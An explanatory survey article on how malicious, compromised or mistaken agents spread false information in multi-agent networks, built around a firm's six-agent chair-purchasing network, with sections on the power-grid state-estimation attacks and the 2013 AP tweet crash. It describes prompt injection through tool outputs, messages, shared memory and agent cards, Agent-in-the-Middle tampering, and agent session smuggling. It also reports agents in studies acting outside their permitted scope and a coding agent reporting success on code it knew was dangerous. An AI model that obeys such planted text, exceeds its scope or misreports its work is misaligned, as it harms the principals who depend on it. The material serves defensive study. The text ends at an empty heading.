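# Malicious agents in multi-agent networks: how they spread false information and manipulate automated decisions, and how to defend against them

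## Networks of automated agents and the attackers inside them

A multi-agent network is a group of automated programs, called *agents*, that exchange messages and reach decisions together. Each agent receives information, decides what to do and acts for a person or organisation, its *principal*. Computer scientists have worried about dishonest agents since the early 1980s, when the agents were components of a computer system that had to agree on a value. Many of today's agents are built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and do office work. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three agents that plan a trip together. One compares flights, another handles the hotel, and a third settles what the travellers want before anything goes ahead.

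Dividing work like this is only useful if the agents accept most of what the others tell them, but that trust also makes the network vulnerable. An agent that lies, or one that an outsider has taken over, can introduce a false statement that changes what other agents conclude, and some of those agents can spend money. Researchers have proposed defenses such as voting protocols, identity checks, records of where a claim came from, isolation and detection, but each stops only some attackers.

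### How an agent built on a language model works

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists what an agent adds to a bare language model: it takes in its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans, and changes things outside itself by calling tools or messaging other agents. The language model takes in text, called its *context*, and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary program assembles the context. It puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) first, then the task, then any messages from other agents, tool results, and notes copied from memory that have come in since. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, such as a database query or a bank transfer, the program executes it, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again.

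The developer's rule, a colleague's message and a line from a supplier's web page all end up as text in the same context window. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, describe the sources as "flattened" together, and the model has no reliable record of where a passage came from or what authority it carries. Developers do mark the parts with delimiters and role labels, which the model learned to follow in training, but nothing forces it to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these marks as useful but not a hard security boundary.

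An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests how easily models can be fooled. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and sort them by whose words the model is representing, such as the user's or its own earlier reasoning. The probes were trained on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that they would learn to detect only the tag. When a text's style suggested one role and its tag another, the model represented the text as the role its style imitated and gave it that role's privileges.

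In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in what the model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In the direct form, a user types the text into the system. The indirect form matters more in a network because the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

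Engineers have fixed similar problems before by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands to it, until a new signalling system gave commands their own channel in the 1980s. Databases had SQL injection, where text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command first, so the database cannot read the visitor's text as part of that structure. This fix depends on a formal grammar. Natural language has none, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C therefore thinks it quite possible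 that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further, claiming to prove that perfect prevention is impossible where a model processes instructions and data in one shared representation with no enforced separation. Such a proof would still leave open how rare successful attacks could become, and it would not rule out safeguards outside the model.

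Even if models never obeyed text from the wrong source, false claims would still get through. A *false claim* is a message that states something untrue but gives no instruction, such as a report that a rival supplier has stopped making a certain chair. The agent's job is to read reports and take them into account. Xu and colleagues therefore list this as a separate weakness: an attacker can distort what an agent treats as true when it decides, without giving it any instructions, and the agent then plans on fabricated evidence. The parameterised query has the same limit, because it stores false prices as well as true ones.

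### A purchasing network of six agents

For example, a firm might be the principal of six agents that buy its office equipment. A coordinating agent receives a request, such as one for 200 desk chairs with a fire-safety certificate. It assigns work to the other agents and collects the results. Quote agents A, B and C each ask a different group of suppliers for prices and delivery dates. A compliance agent checks the chosen supplier against the firm's rules on certificates and budget. A payment agent places the order and transfers the money.

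A network's *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In a *star*, the coordinating agent is the hub and the other five talk only to it, which makes five links. Quote agent B can reach the payment agent only through the hub, which may repeat, shorten or drop B's message. In a *complete* network, every agent can write to every other. Six agents then have fifteen links (n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, against n − 1 in a star), and a statement from B can reach all five others at once. Any of them can contradict it to all the rest, but B can also tell A one thing and C another. In a star, only the hub can do that, and a lying hub controls every message the other five receive.

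Many systems add *shared memory*, also called a blackboard in older work, which is a common store that several agents read from and write to. Here it might be a supplier file, where the agents note who delivers late and whose certificates are in order. Shared memory changes the network's topology by connecting agents that don't message each other directly. If messages run in a star but all six agents can read and write the supplier file, B can reach the payment agent by adding one line. That line also stays in the file after the purchase is complete. Chu describes a crafted document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

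### Malicious, compromised, mistaken, Byzantine

Quote agent B wrongly reports that the cheapest supplier's fire certificate has lapsed. The message would read the same whatever caused it, but the fix depends on the cause.

B may be *malicious*, meaning that its owner or operator set it to deceive or harm others in the network. That would be surprising if the firm runs B itself, but less so if it hired B from outside. B may be *compromised*, meaning that its owner is honest but an attacker has taken it over or steers it. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, models this by adding hostile text to only one agent's system prompt. A prompt injection that B picked up from a supplier's page could have the same effect. Or B may just be *mistaken*, for example because it misread a date while following the procedure, with no attacker steering it. *MAS-Shield* (2025), which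 proposes a defence, assumes that agents no attacker has reached follow the protocol but that their language models may still make mistakes.

A *Byzantine* agent is one that may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city and communicating by messenger, some of them traitors who "may do anything they wish". Designers use the term as a worst-case assumption that covers malicious, compromised and broken agents alike. A protocol that tolerates a given number of Byzantine agents therefore also tolerates the same number of agents with milder faults. With ordinary unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so the purchasing network could tolerate only one Byzantine agent out of six.

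In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models and distinguish two kinds of Byzantine agent. *Faulty* agents follow the protocol but produce wrong answers, while *adversarial* agents ignore the protocol and may answer wrongly or tell neighbours inconsistent things. They use "honest" to mean "not adversarial", so a faulty agent is both honest and Byzantine. Three of the seven agents in their test networks counted as Byzantine, but only one was an attacker; the other two ran on a weaker model. According to Lee and colleagues, the remaining agents cannot tell a faulty peer from an adversarial one. They call a faulty peer "temporarily Byzantine" because it may correct its answer after some rounds of revision.

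Other papers use "Byzantine" and "malicious" more loosely, so anyone comparing results has to check the definitions. *TAMAS* reserves "Byzantine" for an agent whose output is inconsistent or nonsensical, and rates it easier to detect than a persuasive one, which is nearly the opposite of a worst case. *BRA-Audit* (2026), on auditing such networks while they run, calls any agent that produces corrupted information "malicious", whether the cause is an attacker, a hallucination or a broken tool. A defence that catches malicious agents in this sense may therefore have caught only unintentional errors.

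Some agents do not fit neatly into these kinds. Suppose quote agent A reads B's note about the lapsed certificate in the supplier file and repeats it to the coordinating agent. A is honest but its message is false, so it belongs with the mistaken agents, and Lee and colleagues would class it as faulty for as long as it keeps the error. If the note had contained an order and A had begun to follow it, A would be compromised. This matters in practice because expelling A would deprive the firm of a working agent and leave the note in the file for the next reader.

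An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a broker runs quote agent C and earns commission from certain suppliers. C passes on three genuine quotes but leaves out a cheaper one from a supplier that pays no commission. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorts the members of a network into three classes. Altruistic members follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would benefit them. Rational members deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit under a known utility function. Byzantine members may do anything for any reason, including to pursue a utility function nobody else knows. If the firm knows about the commission, C is rational, and the firm can try to set C's fees so that the broker gains more by reporting every quote. If the commission is secret, the firm has to plan for C as Byzantine. Whether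 C is also malicious depends on what the firm asked for. Passing on three offers without claiming they are complete is a sales pitch, but presenting them as every offer received is deception, and an operator who set C up to do that has built a malicious agent.

Aiyer and colleagues argued against the simpler approach of treating every self-interested agent as Byzantine, because Byzantine protocols need a limit on the number of bad members, and no limit is credible when every member might gain by acting selfishly. They also noticed that selective behaviour is hard to prove. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a message with the wrong contents, the two signed messages effectively prove its misbehaviour, but a member that gives incomplete information leaves no such evidence.

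### Four questions about an attacker

A claim that a network is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which mainly describes what the attacker wants, controls, knows and cannot do. In the attack Abedini and colleagues study, the attacker wants the network to settle on an outcome the attacker has chosen. It controls one or more agents by prompting them, and can make them authoritative and stubborn. It knows the general objective and at least part of the communication protocol, but not the topology or the other agents' instructions. It cannot inject prompts into honest agents, add or cut links, or send messages outside its turn. Chu also considers the attacker's position (an outsider, a legitimate user, or someone in the supply chain) and its persistence, meaning whether it gets one interaction or a long campaign.

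Suppose the attacker in the purchasing network is a supplier of overpriced chairs that has taken over quote agent B. The supplier wants the firm to buy 200 of its chairs at 130 euros each, although another supplier offers equivalent ones at 100, so the firm would overpay by 6,000 euros. The attacker controls B's instructions, and through them every message B sends and every line B writes in the supplier file. It knows the message format, the size of the order and that a compliance agent will look at certificates, because B has access to this information in its work. It does not know what A and C have found, or how the coordinating agent weighs quotes against each other. It cannot send messages in another agent's name, rewrite the other agents' instructions, change the topology or make a payment.

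B has no access to the money, so it has to get the payment made through the firm's ordinary procedure. The obvious way is to discredit the cheaper suppliers by reporting, for example, a lapsed certificate for one and a three-month delay for another. An attacker able to register new agents at will (Sybil identities) could make them appear to corroborate B's claims. An attacker that controlled the coordinating agent could misreport what A and C had found and would hardly need B.

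Assumptions about what the attacker cannot do deserve the most suspicion, because a real attacker may not respect them. These assumptions vary widely between designs. *MAS-Shield* lets the attacker coordinate corrupted workers with corrupted auditors, the agents meant to check the workers, but assumes that the attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes nothing about how the language models reason. It relies on the code that intercepts each proposed action and tests it against a policy, so its guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can alter that code.

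### False beliefs, wrong actions and stolen data

The supplier's plan does two kinds of damage. First, the coordinating agent and the compliance agent form the false belief that the cheaper chairs lack a certificate. Second, the network takes a wrong action by paying 26,000 euros instead of 20,000.

A false belief does not always lead to a wrong action. If the compliance agent checks the certificate with its issuer, the false belief does no harm on this order, though the line in the supplier file may mislead an agent on a later one. A wrong action can also occur without any false belief about the chairs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* considers an attacker who compromises one agent to make another perform an unauthorised action. An injected order to the payment agent could send money abroad while all the network's records about prices and certificates stayed accurate. Xu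 and colleagues locate the danger in the tools. An agent with tools acts on its user's behalf with that user's privileges, so manipulation that would once have produced incorrect text now produces an incorrect action.

Studies of the two harms define a successful attack differently. Abedini and colleagues count an attack as successful when the network converges on the attacker's outcome or a majority of agents adopt its opinion. Against a policy monitor, an attack succeeds when an unauthorised action executes. The chair fraud would succeed by the majority test but might not by the monitor's, because the firm's rules allow it to buy certified chairs within budget, so every step of the payment was authorised. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* explicitly excludes from its guarantee any unsafe action that the policy itself permits.

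Security engineers divide harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data theft is a breach of confidentiality, while false beliefs and wrong actions are breaches of integrity. Chu finds that integrity is the main target at every layer of an agent system, because the harm mostly appears as actions contrary to what the user intended. The same methods of attack can cause both kinds of breach. An injected instruction that corrupts a purchase could also make an agent hand over customer records. The defences overlap less. A filter on outgoing data might protect the records, but it would not stop the false certificate report, which never has to leave the network.

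## Where false information enters the network

In the example, the supplier of overpriced chairs has taken over quote agent B, but it could have introduced false information in other ways. A network's *attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can alter what an agent reads. The purchasing network has seven such places: outside documents and web pages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, the channel that carries those messages, the coordinating agent, the supplier file, and the directory where agents describe themselves.

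The obvious first defence is a filter at the network's edge that blocks incoming text if it looks like an attack. It might stop a web page that openly orders its reader to send money. But a page with a false price doesn't look like an attack, so the filter lets it through. The filter also never checks the messages agents send each other.

### Web pages, documents and tools

The easiest way for an attacker to introduce false information is to publish a web page or send an email, because neither requires access to the firm's systems. Suppose the supplier publishes a page saying that a competitor has discontinued its 100-euro chair. When quote agent A searches for that chair, the page's text enters A's context as one search result among others. The filter could stop it only if it already knew which chairs are still in production, which is the information A is supposed to find.

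An attacker who controls a tool, or the data it fetches, has fewer true results to compete with. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources through programs called MCP servers. Suppose the compliance agent looks up certificates through an MCP server that another company operates. That company controls both the tool description the agent reads and the answer the tool returns. A false answer of "expired" looks exactly like a true one. The firm has also approved this server, so the firm's edge filter may let the answers through unchecked.

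The number of such servers that are hostile is hard to estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged, not 22% of all MCP servers. Ox also found that 67% ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify which code is running.

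### Messages from other agents

An attacker using this entry point must control an agent whose messages the others already accept. The attacker can take over an existing agent or offer its own for the firm to connect to. False information sent this way looks like a routine report from another agent in the network.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a case similar to the purchasing network. A compliance agent calls a tool, and the response contains a line telling the agent to ignore its constraints and approve every request. The compliance agent sends an approval to the coordinating agent, which trusts it and passes the approval on without rechecking. The malicious line need not travel beyond the compliance agent, and an approval is a normal message, so even a filter between the two agents might detect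 nothing wrong.

Paul and Nandy's threat model lists 14 attack vectors in four categories. Three are direct injections by a user, and four are indirect injections through tool outputs. The other seven work inside the network, four through messages between agents and three by cascading through a manipulated coordinating agent. Paul and Nandy tried all 14 on a system of six agents. Injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, and 67% of the agents (presumably four of the six) could be made to take at least one action outside their permitted scope, even with guardrails in their system prompts.

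In their tests of the defence they proposed, signing messages and attaching a record of their origin cut injection between agents by 91%. Cleaning the text that crosses each agent's boundary cut indirect injection by 78%. Giving each role only the tools it needs removed every path by which an agent could gain extra privileges. A monitor for unusual message patterns caught 84% of cascading attempts. Together, the four measures reduced overall injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%.

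These figures come from one system and a fixed list of attacks. Paul and Nandy put the success rate of adaptive attackers, who change their method to suit the defence, at over 85% against defences that rely on a single mechanism. The 4.2% would be stronger evidence if it came from attackers who had studied all four layers. Signatures alone would not have helped in the compliance case, because the compliance agent did send that approval. To help, the record of origin would have to show that the approval followed from an outside tool's response.

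A malicious agent can also manipulate another agent gradually, over several turns of conversation. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard through which agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks, allows such conversations. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant that used A2A to ask a malicious outside research assistant for market news. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and over several exchanges the financial assistant revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant added its own processing requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only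 the news summary.

Unit 42 calls this *agent session smuggling*. It published two worked examples but no success rate, and had not seen the attack in real use. It attributes the problem to trust between agents, not to A2A itself, and considers the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent. It also considered MCP less exposed, because MCP servers mostly handle calls separately and keep no state between them. That contrast was weaker than it sounds, because MCP's original design had persistent connections, and sessions disappear only in the version due in July 2026 (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*).

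### The channel between two agents

An attacker may be able to alter messages in transit without controlling either the sender or the receiver. The attacker needs a position on the network between them, which is more plausible if the agents run on different companies' servers than if they share one machine. The altered message still appears to come from an agent the receiver knows. Both agents are inside the edge filter, and the sender's log still shows the original message.

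*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker intercepts and tampers with messages sent to one victim agent. The attacker knows the system's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use, and can't tamper with any other messages. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous instruction to the victim worked, and writes a new instruction. The victim's replies then spread the attack to the other agents.

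He and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-4o agents in four topologies, built with the toolkits AutoGen and Camel. The attacker tried to make the system either refuse every request or produce a specific wrong output. For programming tasks, the wrong output was an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. For multiple-choice questions, it was an answer shifted four letters along, so that B became F. They counted an attack as successful when the system's final output showed the intended behaviour. Success rates ranged from about 41% to 99% across all the combinations.

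The attacker's success depended on the topology and on which agent it picked. On biology questions with AutoGen, it got its wrong letter in 93.1% of cases in a chain of three agents, where each agent hears only from the one before. In a complete network of three, it succeeded in 43.9% of cases, probably because the other agents could object. But that rate rose to 95.3% when the victim was the last agent to speak instead of the second.

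The multiple-choice goal is odd because these questions have four options and F is not among them. A one-line check on the output would have rejected every such answer. The experiment therefore measured how readily agents follow a strange instruction from another agent, and they might have accepted a believable wrong answer more readily. He et al. found something similar with code, where agents accepted the extra function more readily, likely because it did not interfere with the program the user wanted.

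They also attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain, the success rate was at least 75% whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, the rate was zero when the targeted agent played the chief executive or the chief product officer, and between 45% and 69% when it played the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output format of each phase, which leaves little room for a stray instruction in the early phases.

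The channel has the best-established remedy of the seven entry points. If the agents authenticate their messages cryptographically, an outsider without the keys cannot alter a message without detection.

### The coordinating agent

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attacker can use a file or a web page to steer a coordinating agent without controlling it. The paper distinguishes the content that agents produce from the *metadata* that organises their work, such as progress updates and error messages. A coordinating agent relies on metadata to decide which agent to call next, so a false error message can change the plan.

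In the simplest example, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the coordinating agent sends the file-reading agent to open it. The file contains a fake error message stating that it can't be viewed without running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error. The coordinating agent treats it as real and tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer. A filter at the network's edge would have to recognise what looks like an ordinary error message as an attack, and the order to run the file comes later, from the coordinating agent.

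Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and ran each variant of the attack ten times. A run counted as a success if the system would have executed the harmful code. They report average success rates of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups when the attack used a malicious web page, although the per-model figures they print average 49% to 77%. Individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. Three established prompt-injection templates, tested for comparison, succeeded in at most 1% of runs.

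When asked directly to run malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But in the web-page attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials. The logs of some runs contain possible explanations. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then ordered the code to run. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything harmful, so the file-reading agent wrote a malicious script instead, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it.

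Both this study and He and colleagues' used models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The weakness may last longer, because developers want coordinating agents to respond to error messages. An agent that ignored them would be safe from this attack but couldn't do most of the work it is built for.

### Shared memory and document stores

To poison a shared store, an attacker has to get an entry into it and then get an agent to read that entry. If the attacker has compromised an agent with write access, that agent can add the entry directly. Otherwise, the attacker can plant text outside the store and wait for an honest agent to save it.

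If a supplier file is short, every agent may read all of it. Larger stores use retrieval, in which a program compares the current task with the stored entries and copies the closest matches into the agent's context. An attacker can therefore word an entry to resemble an expected task, for instance by naming the chair model and the fire standard that a buyer would ask about. The entry then has no effect until someone orders those chairs.

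Suppose quote agent A reads a false page about a competitor and saves "certificate lapsed in March" to the supplier file without noting the source. Three weeks later, the compliance agent retrieves that line for a different order. Because the line is now in the firm's own records, it looks more reliable than it would on a stranger's web page. The edge filter could have caught the claim only when agent A first read the page, since a lookup in the firm's own file is not incoming traffic. The original page may be gone by then, which also makes the file harder to clean up.

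Attacks of this kind have also worked outside the laboratory. In 2024 work cited by Triedman and colleagues, RoyChowdhury and colleagues used document retrieval to steer the answers of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that many offices use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research teams demonstrated four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, including one that poisoned an agent's memory.

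### Directories of agents

Agents that use A2A find each other through *agent cards*, which list their skills and addresses. The attacker only needs to publish a card where the firm's coordinating agent will look. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* (unrelated to He and colleagues' attack, despite the name) points out that the coordinating agent picks a helper solely from the cards, so an agent can win the work by exaggerating its skills. A new agent whose card claims unrivalled expertise in certified office chairs might displace quote agents A, B and C, and every quote would then come from the attacker.

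An agent card can also contain instructions. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes systems that paste cards into the coordinating agent's context, where the model may treat a line of the description as an instruction. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on the same weakness, calls it a backdoor. The coordinating agent reads the cards while choosing which agents to use, so a malicious agent can do damage without receiving a task. A filter that treats cards as configuration data may not check them for instructions.

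Palo Alto Networks adds two variations. A card can imitate the name and skills of an agent the firm already uses, or a reputable agent can change its card after the firm has approved it. Cryptographic signatures would help against imitation by showing who issued a card, but they don't verify its claims.

### Instructions passed through MCP in October 2026

In October 2026 several outlets reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had shown how malicious instructions could travel from agent to agent inside large organisations. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez.com, names Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government directorate and the US federal government. In the attack it describes, a malicious instruction reaches a minor agent that has weak filters or none, such as a translation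 module. That agent passes the instruction to the next one, which carries it out because it trusts the sender.

The flaw that the organisations fixed was narrower than this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, identifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server fetches a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders cannot reach directly. Google's public advisory rates the severity of its version at 8.0 out of 10, and the fix restricts which addresses the tool may contact. At JPMorgan, according to Mohiuddin, one of two page-fetching tools checked addresses against an approved list, while the other fetched any address it was given.

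Mohiuddin calls the wider pattern *protocol pivoting*. He had described it in June in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document with no official endorsement. First, an injected instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP, and the agent calls a tool against an internal service. Next, the agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first one's identity. In the draft, he tests a scanner for flaws in MCP servers on purpose-built test servers, but does not test the full chain.

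Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec does not think this deserves a new name and regards it as a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команты через MCP*. The attack does begin with prompt injection. Mohiuddin's stronger point is that defences which consider each protocol separately do not address movement from one to another. That idea is not entirely new, since Triedman and colleagues had already described their own attack as a case of the *confused deputy*, a 1988 term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

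The fixes do support Mohiuddin's prediction in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake with web addresses. Stanciuc lists five that did. The fixes are not evidence that an instruction ever passed from one agent to another inside any of those organisations.

### Does securing each agent secure the network?

A network can be insecure even if each of its agents is secure. Secure agents would guarantee a secure network only if the network consisted solely of its agents, testing an agent alone showed how it would behave among others, and no harm could happen unless some agent did something it shouldn't.

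False information can enter a network through parts that are not agents, such as the supplier file and the directory. In their experiments, He and colleagues altered only the messages between agents. Testing agents one at a time does not secure a network's channels, stores and directories, so it is sensible to secure those too.

Testing an agent alone can also give the wrong answer, as GPT-4o's record shows. Triedman and colleagues used a direct request, but a proper test would arguably have included false error messages, and the coordinating agent would have failed it. Developers should run such tests, but training can't help the coordinating agent tell a false error message from a true one when the two read exactly the same. The agent has to check another source, and whether it can do so depends on the rest of the network.

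False information can cause harm even when no agent misbehaves. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) observes that each agent in a chain of this kind may be doing exactly what its designers intended. Suppose the false page about a lapsed certificate deceives quote agent A. A accurately reports what it read. The coordinating agent drops the cheaper supplier, as the firm's rules require. The compliance agent approves the 130-euro chair, which does have a valid certificate, and the payment agent pays. The firm has overpaid, although an inspection of any one agent would find it working properly. The rejected supplier's certificate needed checking, but the procedure doesn't assign that job to anyone.

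## How a false input changes an automated decision

The firm in the example overpaid for its chairs even though every agent did its job. An attacker *manipulates a decision* by choosing an input that makes the outcome wrong although every agent applies its rule correctly.

A false input can manipulate a decision while the rule and the software work as intended, so inspecting them finds nothing wrong. The inspector has to compare the inputs with the outside world, which usually takes more work than finding a broken rule or faulty software. If an injected line makes the compliance agent approve every request, an inspector can find the violation by comparing the approvals with the rule. Software failures can also be found by inspecting the system. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent a mass of erroneous orders to the New York Stock Exchange and lost about $440 million, according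 to the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. The trouble came from Knight's own system, so an inspection of that system could find it.

This distinction is less clear for language models, because their rule is often a loose instruction such as "find the best offer". If a fake award sways an agent, it is debatable whether the agent correctly applied its rule to a false input or applied the rule badly.

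### Two meters and a power grid

The clearest case involves no language at all. The control centre of a power grid cannot directly observe everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings and uses the estimate to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. Meters fail, so the centre also checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this check with false readings. They used a simplified, linear model of the grid:

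z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities (in their tests, the voltage angle at each junction of the grid), z is the list of meter readings, and e is the meters' random error. H is a matrix that gives the readings each possible x would produce. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so the readings overlap. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to precise meters. It then computes the *residual*, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those x̂ implies. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre assumes some readings are bad.

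Suppose two equally precise meters directly measure the same unknown quantity, so the best estimate is the average of their readings. Both meters correctly read 10, and the alarm threshold is 1.

| Attacker's change | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Add 3 to one meter | 13, 10 | 11.5 | +1.5, −1.5 | 2.1 | Yes |
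| Add 3 to both meters | 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0 | 0 | No |

The larger lie does more damage and sets off no alarm. The same trick works in a grid of any size. Let c be the error that the attacker wants in the estimate. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. In the two-meter case, H is a column of two ones and c is 3, so the attacker adds 3 to both readings. In a real grid, the additions differ from meter to meter, but together they match the changes that a different state of the grid would have caused.

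A third meter would not necessarily help. If the readings are 13, 13 and 10, the estimate is 12 and the residuals are +1, +1 and −2. The alarm goes off, but the correct reading has the largest residual. One early method removed the reading with the largest residual and ran the check again, which here would delete the only correct reading. Engineers knew that errors could combine in this way and developed better methods for identifying bad readings. But Liu and colleagues point out that those methods still relied on the size of the residual to detect that anything was wrong, so none of them detects an attack of the form a = Hc.

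The attacker must know H and alter either the right meters or their readings on the way to the control centre. With m meters and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough. Far fewer are often enough, because each meter depends on only a small part of the grid. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who could choose which meters to control usually needed 10 to put a specific error into one chosen quantity. At the grid's weakest point, four were enough for an undetected attack. An attacker limited to a random set of meters needed between 30% and 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

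Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements are hard to meet, because power companies usually keep the configuration of a grid secret and protect their meters. But a commercial map already covered every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America, so the researchers consider it careless to rely on secrecy.

Engineers can prevent the hidden attack by protecting enough meters to determine the state of the grid from those meters alone. In the equation, the attacker's change must be zero at every meter it cannot alter, so any false state would conflict with at least one protected reading. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, so one is enough in the two-meter example. Engineers can also add independent measurements from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, but these help only if the attacker can't alter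 them as well. The purchasing network has the same problem when quote agents A and B both report a lapsed certificate. If one attacker supplied both reports, their agreement is no stronger evidence than two meters reading 13, and an attacker who can invent sources can add as many matching reports as it likes.

### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.9%, according to The Week. Miedema, in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, puts the loss at $136.5 billion, which the market soon recovered.

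It isn't clear that the hackers were trying to move the market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the hoax to a group that supported the Syrian government, but does not mention share trading. The hackers may have meant to deceive human readers, and the fall in prices may have been a side effect.

Reporters also disagreed about the role of automated trading. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, cites Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people sold first and programs joined in once prices were falling. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, states as fact that a program searching for words such as "explosion"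 and "White House" started the fall, possibly at a small firm. But regulators had not identified any such firm, and Rogow's sources, programmers and traders, did not name one. The 15-second gap favours Hunsader's account, though a slow program could also explain it. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* concludes that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to say what caused what.

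According to both accounts, programs that follow the market probably made the fall steeper. The input to those programs was true, because prices were falling. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* notes that the trading algorithms worked as their designers intended, so this was a case of false input rather than broken software.

Some automated traders avoided the crash. Rogow reports that their programs compared the tweet with dozens of other signals, including other verified news sources and the location the tweet came from. When nothing confirmed the story, the programs stopped trading instead of selling in response to one false message.

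### Agents that buy lunch

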